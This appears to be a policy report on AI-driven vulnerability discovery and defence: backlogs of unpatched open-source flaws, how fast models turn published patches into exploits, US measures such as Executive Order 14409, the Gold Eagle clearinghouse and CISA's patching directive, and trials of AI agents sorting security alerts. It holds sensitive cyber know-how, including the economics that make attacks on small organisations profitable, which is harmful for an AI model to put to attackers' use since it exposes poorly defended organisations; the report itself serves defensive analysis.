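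Estimates of how long the backlog would take to clear depend heavily on which count is used. The ledger shows 202 fixes in five months, or about 40 a month. At that pace, it would take more than four years to fix the 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported by September but not marked fixed. By the dashboard's count, about 84 flaws were fixed a month and roughly 1,880 remained, which would take a little under two years to fix at that pace.

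Even by the more favourable count, maintainers in November were patching about 93 flaws a month and had 4,458 left, which would take four years at that rate. The ledger's 15 fixes in ten weeks would imply more than fifty years, which is implausible. These figures aren't forecasts, because maintainers will probably fix the worst flaws first and decide that some aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic could send fewer reports.

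A second backlog, earlier in the process, consists of candidates that nobody has reported. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, estimated in June that sending all 23,019 findings to maintainers would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. The models have added almost 15,000 candidates since then.

### How serious are the flaws?

A long backlog matters less if most of the flaws in it are minor. By September, the ledger included severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers for some findings. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

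Maintainers know things that a model reading the code may not, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw or whether users already know not to open untrusted files with the program. They may also be lenient about their own code. They agreed with about 56% of Claude's serious ratings, assuming that Claude also rated as serious every flaw that they did. The outside security firms, which have no reason to be lenient, confirmed a similar share of its serious ratings in May, 62.4%. As a rule of thumb, about three in five of the flaws that Claude rates as serious are serious.

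The validity rate also overstates the share of findings that will lead to a new fix. By November the firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Results have been much worse for curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast range of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in May that after hours of checking, five "confirmed" findings came down to one low-severity flaw. By November he had assessed 25 of a further 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. By contrast, testers who checked 97 serious findings across 48 projects for Anthropic rejected only one as invalid, although 11 duplicated known issues or other findings. Curl may have few flaws left to find because it has been examined unusually closely. Many of its reports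 also came through OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that sends the model's findings to maintainers without human review.

OSS Scanner removes Anthropic's bottleneck by having maintainers check the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, because many others are overwhelmed. That restriction is sensible, but the projects with the least spare time get no faster help. Overload also creates security risks. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, which attackers can also read.

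### Repairing your own code

Organisations that own the code they scan have done far better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of its Firefox browser, version 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. By comparison, the 680 open-source projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November had patched 629 flaws in total.

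Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although "issue" is a looser term than "vulnerability" (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

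The owner of the code has paid engineers who know it, can ship a patch without outside approval, and is harmed if the flaw stays. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings may have none of these advantages. But volunteers can keep up with fewer, better reports. KIberblick, a German site that runs a small AI scanning service, says it checked and reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and that 80% now have fixes. However, it is describing its own product, and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,087.

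Much of this repair work did not need a restricted model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Maintainers in the Mythos Preview project had patched 97 by about the same date. This suggests that a government agency would gain most from access where it owns the software and employs people who can change it. Where it relies on free libraries like wolfSSL, another team with the model would mostly add to a queue of bug reports that is already too long.

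### Would an attacker have found it?

A patch prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw and used it against a system that now has the patch, and most flaws are never used in an attack.

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's 442 CVEs are only about 0.5% of the year's total, so the surge extends far beyond Project Glasswing. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that has stayed roughly level.

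Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays level, doubling the total means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. But the percentage is less reliable than it looks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the total. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of records without any change in the software. Catalogues of exploited flaws also date each flaw by when it was listed, which can be long after the attacks began, and they omit flaws that attackers use without anyone noticing.

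At a rate of 1.4%, attackers would have used about nine of the flaws fixed by Anthropic's 629 patches. The real number could be much higher. Developers patch many flaws before attackers learn about them, so the 1.4% leaves out flaws that would have been exploited if left unpatched. The number could also be lower if attackers ignore obscure libraries.

Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws Anthropic discovered, while the general rate would predict about six. VulnCheck thinks the flaws were not very useful to attackers. Successful patching could equally explain the lower number, and with numbers this small the difference could be chance, so this record does not settle whether AI can fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar exploitation rate for AI discoveries in general in July.

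Defenders need a better way than severity scores to decide what to patch first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering evidence of exploitation, how exposed the system is, and what the business would lose. These criteria help with flaws attackers already use, but they can't identify flaws that nobody has found yet.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A flaw's rediscovery rate is the chance that an attacker finds it independently. Two well-known estimates predate capable AI models. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 secretly held exploits and found that outsiders discovered around 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked mainly at browsers and Android, where many people search the same code, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. At the lower rate,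 most flaws that a defender finds and patches in a given year are ones no attacker would have found that year.

AI should raise the rate of rediscovery, because people with similar models will tend to find similar flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the company is seeing more rediscovery but gives no number. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, compared with 202 marked fixed. In one case, the security company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

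Anthropic's ledger counts a finding as a "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck is wrong to treat the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that others were getting there first. EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) that the ledger used a different label for such entries in August, and that the apparent jump from two duplicates may therefore not be real.

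Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, so Anthropic's models keep finding the same bugs. If an attacker's model searches in a similar way, it may well find them too. This evidence is indirect, and nobody has yet published a good measurement of how often defenders' and attackers' models find the same bugs. That rate matters a great deal for whether AI can fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, and for whether a government that finds a flaw can safely keep it secret.

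### The patch gap

Releasing a patch can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw. The time between a patch's release and its installation by users is called the patch gap, and AI has made attackers faster at exploiting it.

In June Axios reported that Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview by giving it patches for flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows. The model produced its first demonstration of a Windows flaw in 31 minutes. It crashed the system with 18 of the 21 Windows flaws and built eight full exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours. With Firefox it succeeded on eight of 18 patches. This kind of work used to take weeks. Defenders had the model first, but Ament and colleagues found that by the autumn a downloadable model could do similar work.

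Attackers are also quick outside the laboratory. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 reported by Pogorelec (2026). Aspen Digital (2026) cites a mean time from disclosure to exploitation of under one day, from Zero Day Clock. Both figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers ever exploit, and attacks that begin before disclosure can greatly lower the mean.

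Organisations have meanwhile become slower to install fixes. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. An organisation may protect most of its machines long before it reaches the last one, but 43 days is about 180 times as long as the slowest of the Windows exploits took to build.

A patch can therefore leave some users worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a 2% chance of finding and using a hidden flaw within a year. Once a patch is public, that chance rises to 10%, but attackers can only reach systems that haven't installed it. If 90% of systems install the patch promptly, the average system's risk is 10% of 10%, or 1%, which is half the original risk. If only 70% install it, the average risk is 3%, which is higher than it would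 have been without the patch.

In general, publishing a patch reduces the average risk when

**share of systems left unpatched × chance of attack once the patch is public < chance of attack if the flaw had stayed hidden**

AI raises both the chance that attackers find a flaw themselves and the chance that they exploit it once a patch is public. If the first chance is 20% and the second is 50%, the patch helps as long as more than 60% of systems install it. The risk of rediscovery makes the defenders' work worthwhile, because a flaw that attackers will soon find anyway is not safe to leave unpatched. It is also the best argument for using a head start to fix old, widely installed software, provided that users install the patches before the head start ends.

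Similarly, Anthropic no longer believes that a flaw will stay private for months, and it expects maintainers to use AI to help write fixes. For reports it sends from January 2027, it will therefore publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. Some maintainers may miss the shorter deadline, which would give attackers a description of an unpatched flaw. About one in eight reported flaws had been patched by November, so this could happen often unless Anthropic sends fewer reports or grants many extensions.

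Anthropic will agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, and gives critical infrastructure as an example. Browsers update themselves, and their makers employ security teams, so Firefox users may have the patch within days. A factory controller that contains wolfSSL may need its manufacturer to build and test a new version, and then a planned shutdown to install it, and many operators lack the staff for that. Defenders are ahead of attackers on browsers but probably not on controllers, and a catastrophic attack is more likely to go through a controller than through an updated browser.

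## What can governments add to cyber defence that companies cannot?

Companies and volunteers did most of the repair work described so far. Mozilla can fix Firefox whether or not any government has a frontier model. Government access therefore adds to cyber defence only where the state does work that companies can't do or have no reason to do. Five kinds of work might qualify: repairing software the government wrote, testing classified networks, ordering agencies to install patches, ranking flaws by what adversaries plan to attack, and paying for defence that no market provides.

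Some of this work doesn't need a frontier model. For example, an official can order an agency to install a patch without AI. A task therefore supports the case for government access only if companies can't do it and a frontier model helps the government do it better.

### What Executive Order 14409 asked for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It touches on most of the five kinds of work. The order gave the Pentagon, and the committee that oversees the security of classified and military systems, 30 days to make cyber defence a priority, but left the method to them. It directed CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, to issue binding directives to other civilian agencies and to expand programmes that supply AI-enabled defensive tools. CISA also had to help state and local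 authorities and critical infrastructure operators get such tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". The order's examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, also within 30 days. Other provisions directed officials to look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection, widen a hiring scheme for security specialists and prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

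Agencies carried out at least two of these instructions. CISA issued a directive on patching eight days after the order, and the White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days late. It is unclear how much help has reached the hospitals, banks and utilities. The order brought no new money, and in July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that it was therefore unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse or for services to local authorities. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

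Much of the work fell to CISA, which staff cuts had already weakened. According to Starks's *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (2026), CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has won praise, but by November the legal time limit on his acting role was running out and the White House had no apparent nominee. Later that month, the White House was reorganising its own cyber staff after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

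In September, CISA also ended its weekly round-ups of new vulnerabilities to concentrate on helping organisations choose what to fix (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). That was probably sensible, because at this year's rate a complete weekly list would contain about 2,200 flaws, and few organisations could do much with it.

### The government's own code and networks

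Organisations that own the code they scan have gained the most from frontier models, and governments own a lot of code. Some of it is classified or written for a single agency, so no outside company will scan it. The most direct measure of what government access adds would be how many flaws CISA has found and fixed in government software by scanning it with Mythos Preview.

Government software has flaws to fix. In October CISA updated Malcolm, its own tool for analysing network traffic, to fix 13 kinds of weakness, including default passwords and an important function that required no login, according to gHale (2026), in *CISA Fixes Malcolm Tool*. It is unclear whether AI helped to find them. Because Malcolm is open-source, anyone with a good model can scan it, so it is a weaker argument for government access than secret code would be.

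Classified networks are the best-known example. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, the director of the NSA, had told him Mythos got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. *The Economist* cited the remark, and it spread quickly online.

Defense One reported that the magazine's defence editor later posted a correction from an unnamed American official. The official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was part of a red-team exercise to test the security of internal networks. Some later writing omits the correction. For example, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats that the model reportedly could breach the government's most sensitive classified systems in "hours".

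The correction makes the episode less alarming, but it doesn't show that the model performed badly in the test. A red team is supposed to break in. Both accounts are also second-hand, and an agency whose networks had failed a test would have a reason to play down the failure.

The public accounts omit most of the details needed to judge the result, including how many networks the team tested, where it started and how much the human testers did. The starting point matters because red teams often begin with an account inside the network, which an outside attacker would first have to obtain, and classified networks normally have no direct connection to the internet. There is also no comparison with the same testers working without the model, who might have broken into the same systems more slowly. Any protection from the exercise depends on someone fixing the weaknesses it exposed.

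Testing classified networks is the clearest case for giving a government access. Outside companies can't test these networks on their own initiative, and even a contractor with security clearance could use a frontier model there only if the government had arranged for one. The work also fits within narrow defensive access because it needs a small team with a defined task.

### Ordering agencies to patch

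A software company can publish a patch but can't make its customers install it. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install it. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June, requires them to fix dangerous flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. One reason CISA (2026) gave is that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions, set out in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*:

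- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

Deadlines range from three to 60 days, and some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. In the most urgent cases the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in, because installing a patch doesn't usually remove an intruder, as HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* explains. CISA's guidance gives agencies two hours after a flaw joins the list to determine whether it is one of these cases, and up to three days to report what they found.

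CISA has since set some very short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, agencies had until Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The flaws could let hackers take over government web servers without a password, according to *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

If agencies meet the three-day deadline, they will patch much faster than most organisations, which take weeks to install a fix everywhere. But a frontier model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, so an agency that takes the full three days could be exposed for most of that time. Agencies also need enough staff to meet the deadline.

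The directive does little to support the case for frontier access. AI made patching more urgent, but the directive doesn't rely on AI to do the patching, so a government with no frontier model could have issued the same order. It also covers only federal agencies. CISA encourages everyone else to follow it, but other organisations, such as water utilities, can ignore the advice.

### Knowing what adversaries want

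Choosing the right flaws to fix can matter more than fixing more of them. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 unpatched flaws and time to fix 100, and attackers will use 14 of the 1,000, in line with the 1.4% rate for recorded flaws. If the organisation chose 100 at random, it would fix one or two of those 14. With a ranking that put ten of them in the first 100, it would prevent about seven times as many attacks for the same work.

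Intelligence agencies may produce a better ranking than companies, because they sometimes learn what a foreign state is preparing to attack. Their advantage is smaller for past attacks, which companies also track. The security company Mandiant, for example, reported that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026, *Beyond Glasswing*).

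Secrecy limits how much officials can share. An agency can raise a flaw's priority on a public list without explaining why, but a sudden change might still reveal to an adversary that it is being watched. Governments could make good use of a frontier model by matching intelligence reports to thousands of new flaws, but this depends on scarce intelligence that they already had before they had the models.

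### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle is meant to combine this knowledge with the flood of reports from AI. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, CISA and CISA's parent department. It works inside an existing platform called VINCE, through which researchers, software makers and analysts already discuss flaws in private. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE. A report should go through five stages:

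1. A company, researcher or agency submits the flaw through VINCE.
2. Analysts and automated tools check that it is real.
3. They compare it with known flaws and remove duplicates.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws matter most and help to fix them.
5. The clearinghouse sends the findings and patches to software makers, agencies and infrastructure operators.

Before Gold Eagle, the checks were slow and manual. Slides from April in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describe how CISA's analysts searched existing CVE entries and old cases, opened a case, put the researcher in touch with the software's maker and asked the maker to confirm the flaw. If necessary, a laboratory assessed how much damage the flaw could do. Gold Eagle is supposed to automate much of the early sorting, while people who find flaws without AI keep using VINCE.

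At the launch, officials said that Gold Eagle was already receiving and validating reports but that they were still building a system to distribute them without leaks (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). They also planned to search for flaws themselves with models such as Mythos. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, and the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

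### Is the clearinghouse worth having?

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, sees "real value" in a well-run clearinghouse. She told Cybersecurity Dive in August that it could check findings before they reach maintainers, remove duplicates and send fixes to everyone affected. Anthropic's models often report the same bug more than once. Several companies scanning the same code with similar models would presumably produce many more duplicates, and no company can see all the others' reports.

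Governments may be less useful for checking whether findings are real. Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at filtering them out. A high proportion of Anthropic's reviewed findings were valid, which supports his view. Lorenc does think government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Operators often don't know that their equipment contains a vulnerable library, and when no patch will fit an old industrial system, they need advice on other ways to protect it.

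Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, thinks the private sector is doing a great job and the government doesn't need to step in. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have all started projects to coordinate the repair of flaws. Stamos is too generous to the private sector, since most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported remain unpatched. But the main shortage was maintainers' time, and a clearinghouse helps with that only if it reduces the number of reports or supplies people to write patches.

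Stamos's other, stronger argument is that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships instead of creating something new. Congress gave CISA the job of coordination, but the administration then cut its staff, ended an important forum for collaboration and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos still wants the government to coordinate, but through a different agency. Moussouris similarly argues that the Treasury lacks CISA's mission and its long relationships with researchers and software makers. The Treasury does know the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos.

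Moussouris also doubts that the Software Engineering Institute's coordination team has enough analysts, and warns that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. She worries too that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target, because a thief could get them all in one place instead of breaking into a thousand separate projects.

These two problems make each other worse. The average number of flaws in the store is the number that arrive each day times the average number of days they stay unpatched. If 50 arrive each day (an invented figure) and each takes ten days to fix, a thief would find about 500. If a shortage of analysts extends that to 60 days, the thief would find about 3,000. Hiring more analysts would therefore also reduce the number of flaws a thief could steal.

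The government's recent security record gives some reason to worry. CISA accidentally exposed keys to its own cloud systems publicly, according to Bennet (2026), in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*. In November, hackers broke into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). The next day, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau was reported to have taken systems offline after a hack (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). None of these incidents involved VINCE, which a university institute runs on the government's behalf. But they show that the agencies responsible for Gold Eagle get hacked and make mistakes, and any plan for a central store has to allow for that.

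Companies also have legal reasons not to report their flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warns that a bank that reports its own flaws to Gold Eagle could attract regulators' attention or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies had little detail about what protection they would get. Much of that protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the Act. The law firm Wiley's briefing *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised companies to consider whether contracts could protect them instead.

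Most of these judgments date from Gold Eagle's first two months, so they are about its design, not its results. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would know whether the programme had helped. The most useful measure would be the time from report to installed patch, compared with the time for similar flaws that didn't go through Gold Eagle. The number of reports received would be a poor measure, since AI models can produce reports far faster than anyone can act on them.

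The clearinghouse seems worth having if it stays small and focuses on ranking flaws and warning operators. Moussouris similarly advises building capacity deliberately and not trying to cover all critical software. A smaller programme would also keep fewer unpatched flaws in one place.

### Organisations that can't use what they get

Warnings and patches are of little use to organisations that don't act on them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls such organisations "trailing-edge". They rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late.

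Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows how this can happen even at a large firm. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, which circulated the warning widely and patched within days, but staff missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and went unnoticed for 76 days. They stole records on about 148 million Americans.

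In this case, the government knew about the flaw, judged it serious and warned Equifax. But Equifax had no reliable inventory of its software and depended on employees to remember what was running where. An audit years earlier had recommended an inventory and automatic patching, but the company had not acted on it. A better AI model at Homeland Security would not have helped, although one connected to Equifax's own network might have found the forgotten application.

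Many organisations spend little on security because attackers have never bothered with them. Murphy and Stone argue that this was often a reasonable bet, since skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Roughly speaking, a criminal attacks when

**chance of success × payoff > cost of the attack**

If a small clinic would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 10% chance of working, the attacker can expect $2,000. That wouldn't cover $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time, but it would easily cover $50 of computing, roughly what AISI paid for one attempt at its simulated corporate network with an open-weight model. At that price, the attack would be profitable even with a 1% chance of success. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of arrest.

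A clinic's owners may still underinvest once they understand this, because much of the damage falls on patients and others they rarely have to compensate. This is the usual economic argument for public spending, and it is strongest for critical infrastructure, where the outsiders harmed may be an entire town.

Access to a frontier model alone would not help such organisations much. A rural hospital mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so it can't repair the flaws a model finds. It could use a model to list its machines, find missing patches and watch for intruders, but somebody would have to connect the model to the network, check its work and make sure it didn't switch off anything a patient needed.

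Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. The government would begin by choosing whom to help first. It could work through cloud providers and companies that manage security for many customers, since improving one product can protect thousands of organisations. Or it could start with energy, water, transport and communications, where failure would do most harm. They also suggest considering recovery time, because a well-protected grid might be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

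The programme would then turn models into tools that a hospital or utility can use. National laboratories could provide "digital twins", detailed simulations of control systems, so developers could test tools without endangering real equipment. ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch security flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals for testing. CSIS finds that the best results from AI-enabled defence still come from controlled or pilot settings, which is a good reason to test in stages.

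Finally, the government would pay for engineers to work inside the organisations that need help. Security companies have little incentive to serve small customers with unusual equipment, and hospitals can't match banks' salaries. CSIS likewise wants Congress to fund defence for local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. In August, California announced its own AI programme to find flaws in state systems and critical infrastructure and respond to attacks on them.

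The engineers are probably the most valuable part of this plan and the hardest to expand, because each can be in only one hospital at a time, whereas organisations can copy a tool for almost nothing. That favours starting with the companies that already manage security for many customers, and sending engineers only where a failure could endanger many lives.

CISA already does some work of this kind. It recently ran test attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations and found that one failed to detect and contain the threat (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings*). Private firms sell similar tests, but the organisations that most need them are often the least likely to buy them.

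In most of these proposals, the state supplies money, staff and coordination, while a security company or the hospital itself can use the frontier model. A government might need its own access to develop and test the tools, but it wouldn't need to give the model to its wider workforce.

### Britain's different arrangement

Britain keeps civilian cyber defence closer to its intelligence services than the United States does. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses and public services, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its staff can in principle use secret intelligence directly when they decide which flaws are urgent, whereas CISA has to get much of it from the NSA. But a company may hesitate to report an unpatched flaw to the NCSC because other parts of GCHQ break into foreign networks.

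The two countries largely agree on how to handle vulnerability reports. In July the NCSC joined CISA, the NSA and Dutch and Japanese agencies in publishing CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to receive reports from outside researchers. Under this approach, each report goes to the organisation that can fix the flaw, which avoids the danger of storing reports centrally. However, nobody sees all the reports, and the approach works poorly for organisations with no one to read them.

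Britain also has many trailing-edge organisations. A government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Close ties between defenders and intelligence officers can produce better warnings, but most British businesses would still install updates late.

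## Does AI help governments see and stop attacks already under way?

When organisations install patches late, some attackers get in, and the damage depends on how soon somebody notices them. Equifax's attackers went unnoticed for 76 days. Defenders can shorten that time by monitoring their own networks for intruders and by gathering threat intelligence so that they know what to look for.

### From raw data to a decision

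Monitoring starts with logs, the records that computers keep of logins, programs, files and connections. Software checks the logs against rules and raises an alert when an entry matches. The alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts in large operations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that hardly any are real break-ins.

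Suppose an account logs in from London and, 20 minutes later, from Singapore. A thief may have the password, or the employee may be using software that routes traffic through another country. A model can look up the account's earlier logins, check what it did next, rank the alert and write a summary. An analyst then closes the alert, or locks the account and isolates the laptop. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a security chief says their company, which has more than 150,000 employees, already uses a language model to sort such alerts.

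Threat intelligence draws on material such as malware samples, victims' reports and, in an intelligence agency, intercepted communications. Analysts can use a model to explain what a piece of malware does, translate a message, or detect that two attacks used the same server. If an analyst agrees that the attacks are linked, the agency can warn the likely targets.

Both kinds of work depend on knowing what normal activity looks like. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a 14-month field study in a large university's security centre, describes how analysts combined formal procedures with local knowledge of the university's systems and users. Without that knowledge, a model may be unable to tell a nightly backup from data theft.

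### Trials with human analysts

The most careful trial comes from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts from outside the company to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 suspicious emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, a second saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know AI was involved, and a third worked without the agent.

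Analysts who had the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the original 93 emails. In a more pessimistic scenario, where the agent made errors and a fifth of the emails were malicious, analysts with the agent found 3.1 times as many.

About 83% of the gain came from emails that no human would read, because the product closes those it judges safe. The rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations. If the agent wrongly judges a malicious email safe, no analyst will see it. With an agent that missed a fifth of malicious emails, the combined system caught 70%, while analysts alone caught 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

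Bono also planted mistakes by labelling some malicious emails as safe and attaching a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false label missed 46% of these emails, while those without the agent missed 17%. Each analyst saw only one such email, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Bono concludes that there is little point in asking people to recheck what the agent has cleared. The result also suggests that human review in general is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has already read the machine's answer.

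An earlier Microsoft trial found smaller gains. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate with an AI assistant, but labels the trial a vendor's evaluation of its own product. Neither trial tested government analysts, and judging a suspicious email is much easier than tracing a foreign intelligence service through a network.

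### Models investigating on their own

Models do best when somebody tells them what to look for. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the logs from a staged break-in and 31 questions about it, usually along with the answers to earlier questions. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points at about 31 cents per question. The open-weight Kimi K3 earned 87.1%.

Those scores partly reflect memory. The exercise has been public since 2017, and Opus 4.8 scored 50% when it was given the questions without the logs. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6% without the logs and 88.4% with them, so its score with the logs is better evidence of real investigation.

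Models did far worse without guiding questions. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether they could find the malicious events in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. Across 26 simulated attack campaigns, the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. Kumar runs Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark. The models tested are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to what the best models can do now, but the task is closer to what an analyst faces when no alarm has gone off.

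Sorting existing alerts lies between these two tasks. Tsegai and colleagues replayed a four-day attack and had AI agents investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Agents organised in five standard ways missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They often searched for related activity, found nothing and treated that as proof that the alert was harmless. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79 new ones.

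The researchers then split the work between four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, a third challenges the verdict, and a fourth makes the final decision, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. With the same underlying model, this design missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It sent analysts about 230 alerts, roughly 12 of them false alarms.

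That improvement is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks. Scans of a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and two detection rules had flagged all of those scans and nothing harmless. In hindsight, an analyst could have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts by passing on every alert from those two rules. Only two alerts concerned an intruder gaining extra privileges, so the test provides little evidence about quiet, skilled attackers.

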